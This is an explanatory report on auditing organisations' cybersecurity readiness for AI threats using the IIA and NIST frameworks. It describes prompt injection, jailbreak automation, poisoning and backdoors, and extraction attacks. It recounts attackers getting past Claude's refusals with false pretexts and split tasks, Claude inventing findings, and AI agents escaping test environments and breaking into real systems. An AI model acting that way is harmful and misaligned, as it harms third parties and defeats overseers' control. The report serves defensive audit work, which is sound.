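# Checking an Organisation's Cybersecurity Readiness and Response for AI Threats

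## Readiness, assurance and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

A cybersecurity readiness check examines, before any attack, whether an organisation's defences, staff and plans would withstand one. AI widens what the check has to cover. Attackers may target the organisation's AI systems, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and obey. They may also use AI to break into ordinary systems. An AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text, may do damage inside the organisation that runs it even when no attacker is involved.

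Readiness here means that defences, people and plans are in place and someone has shown that they work. Response means everything the organisation does from detecting an incident until it is operating safely again. The two overlap a good deal, because a response plan is of little use unless the organisation has written and rehearsed it before an incident.

Boards, regulators and customers want assurance, meaning an independent, evidence-based judgement on whether an organisation's risks are under control. They cannot safely rely on the word of the staff who build and run the defences, who usually know most about them but would be judging their own work. Internal auditors, outside auditors, certification bodies and public audit offices all provide assurance. For cybersecurity, they generally compare what they find with a published framework, most often the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) of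 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes standards and has no regulatory powers.

### Assurance and the three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for internal auditors, maintains the definitions that most of the field uses. Its 2020 position paper on the Three Lines Model defines assurance as a statement that raises stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls "when compared to established criteria". To offer more than a personal opinion, an auditor who reports that the defences around an AI system are adequate must be able to name the criteria used, and those criteria must exist before the audit starts.

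Internal auditors may give limited or reasonable assurance, depending on which procedures they perform, when, and how extensively. Reading a security policy and interviewing its author support a weaker conclusion than testing over several months whether staff followed it. Even reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two, is not a guarantee.

Advice is a separate service from assurance. The IIA says that auditors providing advisory services help an organisation without providing assurance or taking over management's responsibilities, on terms they agree with whoever asked for the help. For example, an auditor is giving advice when they point out that an IT team's draft procedure for shutting down an AI agent does not name anyone with authority to use it. If the auditor reports to the board a year later that the procedure exists, that staff have rehearsed it and that it works, they are providing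 assurance. The same auditor can sometimes do both, but an auditor who wrote the procedure cannot credibly provide assurance on it. The IIA expects internal auditors to decline assurance work on anything for which they are, or recently were, responsible.

The Three Lines Model sorts the people inside an organisation by their relation to risk:

- The first line consists of the managers and staff who run operations, and who own the risks that come with them. For an AI agent that handles insurance claims, this would include the claims department that uses it and the IT staff who administer its accounts.
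- The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The IIA lists information and technology security among their possible subjects, alongside legal compliance and quality assurance. A security office that sets the rules for AI agents and tracks exceptions to them does second-line work.
- The third line is internal audit, which answers to the governing body (usually a board) and is independent of management.

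All three lines work at the same time, so their numbers do not indicate a sequence. The lines also do not always match departments. The IIA accepts that one team, or even one person, may combine first- and second-line roles. In security teams, for example, the same people often write the access rules and configure the servers. However, the IIA insists that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their work feeds into management's decisions. An auditor can therefore use a thorough review by the security office as evidence, but not as an independent opinion.

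External assurance providers are outside all three lines. Organisations use them to satisfy laws and regulators, or because management or the board wants to supplement internal assurance.

According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article from a vendor of risk-management software, the UK's financial regulator observed as early as 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised the model internationally in 2013 and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020. On 8 July 2026 it replaced its position paper with a new statement aimed chiefly at boards, though little of substance seems to have changed for a readiness check. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found that the revision keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence and coordination. The Protecht article reaches much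 the same view. It describes the first line as making decisions, the second as improving them, and the third as giving assurance over how the organisation makes them.

### The IIA's 2017 framework for auditing AI

The IIA first set out the task of checking cyber readiness for AI in 2017, in a three-part series for internal auditors. It introduced the subject under the heading of cyber resilience. In the opening part, the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence* borrowed a definition from the accounting firm EY: the ability to resist, react to and recover from cyberattacks, and to change one's environment so that it becomes more secure over time. The IIA's reasoning was that organisations were handing more decisions to opaque algorithms running on very large data sets, so the damage from a breach of those systems would grow. It then named four areas in which internal auditors could make an immediate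 difference:

- giving assurance over the organisation's readiness for cyber threats and its response to them
- telling executives and the board how large the risk is and what the organisation is doing about it
- working with IT and others so that effective defences and responses exist
- helping everyone who deals with the risk to communicate and coordinate.

The second part of the series turned this into a framework with three components (AI Strategy, Governance and the Human Factor) and seven elements, including Cyber Resilience. For each component, the IIA printed a table that pairs audit objectives with activities or procedures. For cyber threats, the objective is "Provide assurance over the readiness and response to cyber threats". The one-sentence procedure is "Leveraging an established cybersecurity framework, work collaboratively with IT and other parties", so that effective defences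 and responses are in place.

The IIA did not name a framework or specify which controls an auditor should test, what evidence would be enough, or how to recognise an "effective" response without waiting for an attack. It did warn that the rows are examples rather than a prescribed audit plan, and that auditors should always adapt them to their organisation. The IIA has since issued a mandatory cybersecurity requirement that fills some of these gaps.

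The row also merges two contributions that the first part of the series lists separately, giving assurance and working with IT on defences. In the table, auditors give assurance about the defences by working with IT to put good ones in place. Read literally, this would have auditors helping to build the defences they assess. The IIA clearly did not intend this, because the first part states that internal audit should neither own nor be responsible for implementing AI processes, policies or procedures. A sensible reading is that auditors and IT share information, agree on the framework and discuss the gaps, while IT builds the defences.

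Other rows in the series are more concrete on the same question. Under data architecture, the IIA suggested that auditors assess whether disaster recovery protocols cover AI failures, including failures of the controls that keep AI within the organisation's rules. Under governance, it suggested testing access controls and checking whether audit trails contain enough information to understand what an AI system decided and why. In the third part of the series, the IIA added stress tests of AI vulnerabilities, based on the techniques banks use to see how they would fare in extreme scenarios. An auditor could combine these rows into the start of a work programme, though it would still lack thresholds and sample sizes.

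The IIA was writing about the threats of 2017. Its main example was Facebook, where holders of fake accounts based in Russia bought advertisements on divisive issues before the 2016 US presidential election. Russia-backed advertisements reached as many as 126 million Americans. The buyers used a working AI-driven product for a purpose its owner had not planned for, and did not need to break into Facebook's systems. The IIA counted such misuse of an organisation's AI as part of cyber resilience. This broader definition was helpful, and it suits today's AI agents better than one limited to break-ins. But the series was written before generative AI was in common use. In September 2024, the IIA updated the framework to cover generative AI and large language models, and added a starter checklist for practitioners (IIA, 2024). The update keeps cybersecurity controls among the things to evaluate,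 and emphasises reasonable assurance because the technology is complex and changeable.

### How the CSF is built

Several frameworks could serve as the "established cybersecurity framework" in the IIA's table, but the CSF is the usual choice. It began as a US government project to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of 12 February 2013 gave NIST a year to create it. According to NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*, the agency collected more than 270 responses to a first request for information, held five workshops, and received over 200 further comments on a preliminary version. It released version 1.0 on 12 February 2014 as voluntary guidance, drawing on standards and practices that industry already used.

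NIST (2024) released version 2.0 on 26 February 2024, dropping critical infrastructure from the title and addressing organisations of every size and sector. It also moved governance out of the Identify Function into a Function of its own and paid more attention to suppliers.

The central part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, is a list of outcomes at three levels, with six Functions divided into 22 Categories, which are divided into 106 Subcategories. Each outcome describes a result to achieve but not how to achieve it. For example, the full text of the first Subcategory under incident mitigation, a Category in the Respond Function, is "Incidents are contained" (RS.MI-01).

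| Function | What it covers | Subcategories | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, roles, policy, oversight and supplier risk | 31 | The organisation understands and monitors the risks of AI tools that it buys from others (GV.SC-07) |
| Identify | Knowledge of assets, risks and possible improvements | 21 | The software inventory includes AI (ID.AM-02) |
| Protect | Safeguards such as access control, training, data security and backups | 22 | IT staff securely configure and patch the software that AI runs on (PR.PS-01 and PR.PS-02) |
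| Detect | Monitoring, and analysis of suspicious events | 11 | Monitoring reveals an AI agent opening files that its task does not require (DE.CM-09) |
| Respond | Management, analysis, reporting and containment of incidents | 13 | Staff revoke the credentials of an agent that is following an attacker's hidden instructions (RS.MI-01) |
| Recover | Restoration of systems, and communication while it goes on | 8 | Staff verify a stored copy of a model and its data before putting it back into service (RC.RP-03) |

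The table's examples for Govern, Identify and Protect come from NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which the agency updated in August 2026. That page spells out no AI examples for Detect, Respond and Recover, so the table applies the general wording of a Subcategory to an AI case, as an auditor working from the Core alone must also do. This is inconvenient because the IIA's word "response" mostly refers to these three Functions. Together they contain 32 of the framework's 106 Subcategories, while Govern alone has 31, but NIST cautions that neither the order nor the size of the framework's parts implies a ranking of importance.

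An organisation should work on Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect all the time, rather than treating the Functions as phases to complete in turn. Work under Respond and Recover happens only when there is an incident, but the organisation should be able to start it at any moment. An auditor can therefore find much of the evidence on the first four Functions in existing inventories, settings and logs. Evidence on Respond and Recover may not exist unless the organisation has had a serious incident or run an exercise.

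NIST supplements the Core with online resources that it can update more often. Informative References link each outcome to more detailed standards, such as individual safeguards in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Implementation Examples give possible steps towards an outcome, and Quick-Start Guides briefly cover single topics.

### Profiles and the gap analysis

No organisation needs all 106 outcomes to the same degree, so NIST provides for Profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes an organisation achieves now and to what extent. A Target Profile records which outcomes it wants to achieve, in order of priority, allowing for expected changes such as new technology. An organisation can have as many Profiles as it likes, each with its own scope. Groups also publish Community Profiles as shared starting points for a sector, a technology or a type of threat. NIST's draft Cyber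 AI Profile is one example.

The gap is the difference between the Current Profile and the Target Profile, and NIST describes five steps for finding and closing it.

1. The insurer defines the scope. It might choose the agent, the company that supplies the underlying model, and the mailboxes and payment accounts that the agent can reach.
2. It gathers information: policies, risk priorities, analyses of what an outage would cost, legal requirements, existing tools and procedures, and who does what.
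3. It creates the Profiles. For containment (RS.MI-01), the Current Profile might record that IT can disable the agent's accounts within about four hours, and only on working days. The Target Profile might call for fifteen minutes at any time.
4. It analyses the gaps and writes a prioritised action plan. In this case somebody has to arrange cover at night and obtain the right to revoke a key that only the supplier can revoke at present.
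5. It carries out the plan and updates the Profile, and then repeats the process as often as it needs to.

NIST describes managers and practitioners preparing the Profiles with direction from executives. Auditors check whether the Profiles are accurate, either during this work or afterwards. They have good reason to look closely, because NIST defines a Current Profile as covering outcomes that an organisation is achieving "or attempting to achieve". An entry for containment may therefore reflect a tested capability or a project that started last month. In the example above, an auditor would want to watch somebody disable the agent's accounts and time how long it takes.

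The Target Profile also needs scrutiny, because the organisation chooses its own target. An insurer that was content with four hours on working days would have no gap to report. An auditor who only checks progress towards the target will not notice if the target is too lax, so part of the work is to ask whether it suits what the agent can do. If the agent can pay out money on a Saturday night, four hours on working days is probably too slow.

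In August 2026 the trade publication TechInformed reported on a draft NIST guide to using AI for CSF analysis. The guide contains prompts for matching an organisation's records to CSF outcomes and generating draft Current and Target Profiles. NIST says this could cut the time needed for a first draft from weeks to hours, and it also calls for approved tools and inputs, and human review. The guide may well help smaller organisations that would otherwise never have written a Profile. It also makes a polished Profile weaker evidence of careful work, so auditors will have to give more weight to tests of the controls themselves.

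### The four Tiers

A Profile lists outcomes. The four Tiers, which are optional, describe how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk in general.

At Tier 1 (Partial), the organisation handles risk case by case, its leaders have limited awareness of that risk, and it knows little about the risks its suppliers bring in. A company whose departments each sign up for AI tools without telling anyone would be at this tier. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), management has approved some risk practices and sets priorities based on actual threats and the organisation's objectives, but no approach covers the whole organisation, and people share security information informally. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the practices are formal policy, staff carry them out as intended, and the organisation reviews and updates them regularly. It also acts on supplier risks, for example through written agreements.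 At Tier 4 (Adaptive), the organisation adjusts its practices in response to its own experience and predictive indicators, uses near real-time information about its suppliers, and considers cybersecurity risks alongside financial risks when it sets budgets.

The step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 probably matters most for assurance. Auditors distinguish a control's design (whether it would work if people followed it) from its operating effectiveness (whether people followed it over a period). Below Tier 3, there may be too little consistent practice to test operating effectiveness.

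NIST encourages organisations to move to a higher Tier when risks or legal mandates are greater, or when a cost-benefit analysis supports it. It does not recommend Tier 4 for everyone. A Tier describes management practice and does not measure resistance to attack. An organisation with Tier 3 practices can still have an AI agent with far too many permissions if its risk assessment overlooked the agent.

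### What the CSF leaves out, and why auditors use it anyway

The CSF does not prescribe controls. Two organisations can both report that they contain incidents, one with an automatic cut-off and the other by phoning an administrator, and the framework does not rank the two. NIST says that the CSF is not a checklist of what all organisations should do, and that outcomes are deliberately flexible where a fixed process would be limiting. It refers organisations to separate catalogues for controls.

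The CSF also has no pass mark or certificate. NIST does not certify implementations and has no plans for a conformity assessment programme. Secure Controls Framework, a private scheme, acknowledges that no official certification exists and offers its own certificate based on a third-party assessment. A customer who receives such a certificate from a supplier should understand that NIST has no part in it. NIST also does not recommend a way to measure whether use of the CSF works, leaving that to each organisation. On AI, NIST said in August 2026 that it had no immediate plans to change the Core.

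These limits are serious for people whose work depends on "established criteria". An outcome such as "Incidents are contained" is only a loose criterion. Before testing it, the auditor and the organisation have to agree on what containment means for the system, how fast it must happen, and which specific controls should achieve it. Two competent auditors could settle these points differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same insurer.

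Auditors still use the CSF, mostly for practical reasons. It is public, and neither the auditor nor the organisation under audit wrote it, so a finding that refers to it is harder to dismiss as personal preference. It covers response and recovery as well as prevention, which closely fits the IIA's objective. Its structure also suits audit work, because an audit finding typically compares what should be the case with what is, and the CSF's Target and Current Profiles already describe both.

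The CSF's familiarity is also a major advantage. Most organisations use it voluntarily, but a 2017 executive order made it mandatory for US federal agencies, and some companies require it of their suppliers. NIST reports translations of version 2.0 into eleven languages. The IT department may well have organised its security programme around the six Functions before an audit, and board members may have seen them in earlier reports. NIST designed the framework partly as a common language for executives, managers and technical staff, and lists auditors among its intended readers.

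NIST states that the Core applies to all the information and communications technology an organisation uses, including AI systems. An AI agent runs on servers, logs in with credentials, reads from databases and depends on suppliers, and the organisation very likely already has controls for all of these. An auditor can therefore start with the existing Profile and check whether anyone has extended it to the agent. Often the simplest useful first test is whether the agent appears in the software inventory.

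## The threats that a readiness check must cover

As well as listing every AI agent, a readiness check must cover three classes of threat: attacks on the organisation's AI systems, attacks that use AI against any kind of system, and harm that the organisation's own agents cause without an attacker.

The three classes overlap, and one incident from July 2026 belongs to all of them. They are still worth separating because each leaves evidence in a different place, and a check designed for one can easily miss the others.

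### Attacks on AI systems

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compiled NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts (is this insurance claim fraudulent?), from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Within each type they group the attacks mainly by what the attacker is trying to violate:

- availability, when the system stops working or becomes too slow or expensive to run
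- integrity, when it gives wrong answers or takes wrong actions
- privacy, when outsiders learn about the training data, the model or other confidential material
- restrictions on use, for generative AI only, when someone gets the system to do what its owner has tried to prevent.

Attacks through suppliers have a separate heading. Many techniques appear under several headings. For example, hidden instructions in an email could make an AI assistant leak data, pay a false claim or stop working, so an auditor who asks only about data leaks will miss the other two outcomes.

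The 2025 edition has only one short section on agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so auditors can take ideas from it but should not yet treat it as an established criterion.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) had pointed to the same gap, rating NIST's taxonomy as only partly covering agents, their tools and supply chains. Cisco sells security products, and the report gives Cisco's own framework the top rating in every row of the comparison. Still, the criticism about agents seems fair, given what NIST has since added.

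### Prompt injection, and why no patch removes it

In direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into an AI system to make it act against its operator's wishes. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an invoice or an email. Suppose an insurer's AI claims agent reads incoming email, and one message contains an invisible instruction to send back other customers' files. If the agent complies, the attacker obtains personal data without logging in to any system.

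The logs would show the agent's account opening an email, opening some files and sending a message, all of which are routine for it, with no malware or failed logins. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only if the insurer had kept both the text the agent read and a record of the actions it took next. A vulnerability scan would not help either, because scanners look for known flaws in particular software versions, and all the software here may be up to date.

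An ordinary software flaw is a mistake at a particular place in the code. The vendor corrects it, customers install the correction, and an auditor can confirm this from the version number. SQL injection, an older attack with a similar name, shows the difference. The attacker types database commands into a form field, such as the surname field, and a badly written program passes them to the database as commands. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never executes the surname.

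A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of text, and generates its output from all of it. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator, which makes it less likely to obey the wrong instruction but does not guarantee that it won't. They also cannot have the model ignore the email, because a claims agent has to take account of what customers write. Filters that look for known attack phrases help somewhat, but attackers can word the same instruction in countless ways.

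Attackers can automate the search for a prompt that gets past an AI system's safeguards. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, a December 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, describes attacks in which software modifies a prompt, evaluates the new version and repeats this until one succeeds. GAO concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to such misuse, even with safeguards in place.

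Auditors should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and use attack tests to estimate how many. It is more useful to examine what the agent could do after following a hostile instruction. An agent that can open only one customer's file at a time and needs a person's approval for every payment is much safer than one with access to the whole customer database, even if both run on the same model.

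### Poisoning, evasion and theft

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a model's training data, either to make the model worse in general or to cause errors on particular inputs. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For instance, an insurer's fraud model might approve any claim that mentions a certain repair shop. Attackers with access to the model itself may instead alter it directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

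By the time the false claims arrive, the only trace of the poisoning may be a few odd records in a dataset assembled a year earlier. The model will have passed its acceptance test, because nobody knew to include the trigger. Chang and colleagues point out that poisoning occurs in training while prompt injection threatens systems in use, so the two need different defences. A readiness check that starts with the live system starts too late for poisoning. Auditors need to see where the training data came from, who could change it, and how the organisation knows that the model in use is the one it tested. An organisation that buys its model usually cannot inspect the original training data, but it can check any data it adds.

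Evasion attacks alter a model's input without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, or made image-recognition systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a photograph of a dented car, doctored so that the model assesses the car as a write-off. Attackers do not need to know how the model works, because they can often succeed by submitting many versions of an input and checking the model's outputs.

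A successful evasion produces a wrong decision with no error message. Accuracy figures give little warning, because developers usually calculate them from inputs that nobody has tampered with. An insurer is more likely to notice the problem if human adjusters regularly recheck a sample of the model's decisions and its testers also use deliberately altered inputs.

Attackers may also want the model or the data behind it. They can break in and copy the files, which existing controls against theft should cover. However, they can also extract a good deal by asking questions:

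- Model extraction uses a large number of queries to build a working copy of the model, or to learn about its internal design.
- Data extraction gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data.
- Membership inference establishes whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model learned from the files of cancer patients, the answer discloses a diagnosis.
- Prompt extraction recovers the operator's confidential instructions.

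Each query is valid and each answer is small, so tools that watch for large file transfers will not raise an alarm. The evidence is a pattern in the query log, which may be spread over many accounts and several weeks. An auditor can check whether the organisation limits queries per account and keeps the log long enough to detect the pattern.

An organisation can inherit any of these problems from a supplier. Chang and colleagues list tampered models in public repositories, compromised training infrastructure and hidden backdoors in the software components that AI systems depend on. The evidence is on the supplier's systems, which the customer's auditors usually cannot inspect. A supplier questionnaire is a weak substitute for inspection because it mostly records the supplier's stated policies. The customer depends on its contractual right to prompt notice of incidents and on independent assurance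 that the supplier has obtained.

### Attacks made with AI

Attacks made with AI cause familiar kinds of harm: stolen data, stolen money and systems that stop working. GAO's technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) found that AI magnifies traditional cyberattacks. Attackers can use it to produce more convincing phishing messages and deepfakes, choose targets more precisely, and attack more of them faster. GAO also reports an emerging trend towards AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input, and describes two cases from 2026, based on industry reporting.

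In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to run a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. These devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone). AI let the attacker reach many targets, but the safeguards that failed were basic ones that auditors have checked for years.

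The June case concerns preparation for attacks. Attackers used AI to build a laboratory for developing malware that security products would not detect. They had several AI agents look for new techniques in security research, match them to known cybersecurity frameworks, try them against different products in test environments and report the results. The intended victims are the users of those products. Malware detection that passed a test last winter might not pass now.

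A third case shows more of how automation works during an intrusion. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

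Human operators chose the targets. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen credentials across systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators mainly approved important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the final choice of what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

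Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was the first safeguard to fail. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts, but the targeted organisations had no control over Claude's training or Anthropic's response. A readiness check should not rely on an AI developer to stop attackers from using its products.

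Anthropic's account needs some caution because the company sees only what happens on its own service, bases its percentages on its own analysis of activity patterns, and does not name the victims. It also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check the results. In 2025 Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it may no longer be much of one. As far as anyone has reported, no human directed the individual steps of an intrusion in July 2026.

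Most of the traces would have looked conventional to the organisations under attack. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and in one example the AI created a new account to keep its access. The attack was unusually fast, at times running several operations per second. An ordinary check can miss this problem because it confirms that alerts exist and that somebody reads them, but not how soon. In Anthropic's report, the theft of a database took two to six hours. An insurer whose staff review alerts every morning might pass the check and still lose a database overnight.

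Auditors also lack an agreed standard for how strong an attack an organisation should prepare for. The experts whom GAO consulted said there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, a year after the espionage report, a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's own internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was only a few months old at the time. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that it was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find.

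The agents exploited flaws in ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, rather than going through Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral considers this a warning for every US company, because weaknesses in everyday business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them.

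Anthropic confirms the intrusion but describes it as limited. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site relaying *Washington Post* reporting, gives the company's account. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and only then turned to the third-party tools. The systems it reached held some business contact details and basic user account records. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights (a model's trained parameters) or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

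The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Each company would benefit from having its account believed. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors already value it at $1.4 billion, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic has a reputation for security to protect. Nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

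They do agree that the way in was through suppliers' software, which is the most important point for a readiness check. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft at the newspaper's request. 凤凰网 reports that Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought that the risk from connected third-party applications is common and difficult, but that Anthropic could still have managed its suppliers better. The safeguard that failed was therefore control over what suppliers' software could expose. Monitoring worked better, as Anthropic says that it flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that staff cut off access the same day.

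### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets for many other organisations, disclosed a more serious case on 16 July 2026. An intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering would have put the users who download them at risk.

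Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes a weekend attack in which agents submitted a malicious dataset, exploited vulnerabilities in the pipeline that processes datasets, and then gained higher privileges. The agents executed tens of thousands of automated actions. The barrier between untrusted outside material and the company's internal systems failed. Any organisation that lets an automated process open files from strangers needs such a barrier, including an insurer that accepts photographs and repair bills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and says it did so largely with its own AI.

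Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the intruder had been its own AI. The Hugging Face case was therefore an attack on an AI supplier, an attack made with AI, and harm by an organisation's own agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports that, the day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

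### Harm without an attacker

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In each of the six, testers had asked Claude to hack into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. They told Claude that the test machines had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment.

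In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, took credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. In the last incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

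The three incidents involved different models, which responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest model identified the targets as real in its written reasoning but carried on, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into so few cases, and auditors should not rely on a model's judgement as a safeguard.

Nobody verified that the machines were offline, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. An agent told that it has no internet access may still be connected, just as a claims agent told not to touch the payments system may still have the password to it. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only on 24 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

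These tests measured hacking ability and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The company says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. An ordinary business agent is less likely to scan 9,000 targets, but it could still delete records or email the wrong files while carrying out a badly described task. Such an incident may harm the organisation, its customers or strangers, and the organisation needs a separate plan for handling it.

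Ordinary security checks are poorly suited to this class of threat because they are designed to detect intruders. An agent that does damage uses an account the organisation issued, often within its permissions, so the security log records authorised work. The agent's transcript is better evidence, if someone keeps it and reads it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) leaves out failures that involve no adversary. Test environments deserve particular attention because people tend to think of them as low-risk and may leave them out of an audit.

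### Which Function should catch each threat

The table below matches each threat to the CSF Functions that offer the best chance of catching it early. The matching is a judgement and not part of the CSF. A well-run organisation would have more than one defence against each threat. Respond appears only once because it depends on another Function catching the threat first.

| Threat | Function | What an auditor would look for |
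|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Protect, then Detect | Narrow permissions for the agent (PR.AA-05); monitoring that links what the agent read to what it did (DE.CM-09) |
| Data poisoning | Identify | Records of where training data came from (ID.AM-07); integrity checks on a model before use (ID.RA-09) |
| Evasion | Identify, then Detect | Tests with deliberately altered inputs (ID.IM-02); regular human rechecks of a sample of decisions (DE.CM-09) |
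| Theft of a model or its data through queries | Detect | Monitoring of query volumes and patterns across accounts (DE.CM-03) |
| Compromise of a supplier | Govern, then Protect | Continuing review of supplier risk (GV.SC-07); limits on what connected software can reach (PR.AA-05) |
| Attacks made with AI | Protect, Detect and Respond | Multi-factor authentication (PR.AA-03); alerts that somebody acts on at any hour (DE.CM-01); containment within minutes (RS.MI-01) |
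| Harm by the organisation's own agents | Protect, then Detect | Network limits that somebody has tested (PR.IR-01); monitoring of the agent's actions as they happen (DE.CM-09) |

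## NIST's draft profile for applying the framework to AI

The CSF's Core contains no outcomes specific to AI, so each auditor has to interpret it for systems such as an insurer's claims agent. NIST is developing the Cyber AI Profile to give everyone the same starting point. This Community Profile goes through all 106 Subcategories and notes what AI changes about each one. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is about 100 pages long.

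### From concept paper to draft

NIST began in February 2025 with a concept paper proposing a profile on three subjects: the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, respondents confirmed that they needed guidelines and agreed that the CSF was the right place to start. NIST then held a public workshop in April and three online working sessions, one on each subject, in August and September.

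NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025. Its staff wrote it with colleagues from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. NIST reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest by the time the draft came out. It held a second workshop on 14 January 2026 to discuss the draft and took comments until 30 January. It received 144 submissions containing more than 1,400 comments, over half of which were technical comments on individual Subcategories. Three more working sessions took place in April and May, and NIST published reports on both workshops in August.

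In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft. The new name follows the change in federal terminology from AI to "Super Intelligence". NIST had planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026. Its roadmap also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft, so a final Profile probably won't be published soon.

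Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible before then. This makes the draft a weak criterion for an audit opinion, though an organisation and its auditor can agree to use it if they record which version they are using. For now, it is more useful as a source of questions. The draft also assumes that the reader already has a cybersecurity programme to add to, so a company that has not yet introduced multi-factor authentication should start with the CSF itself.

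### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The draft sorts its advice into three focus areas, each with a one-word name.

*Secure* covers the AI systems an organisation uses, their data and suppliers, and the other systems they rely on. For the insurer, this means the claims agent, the company that supplies its model, and the mailboxes it reads.

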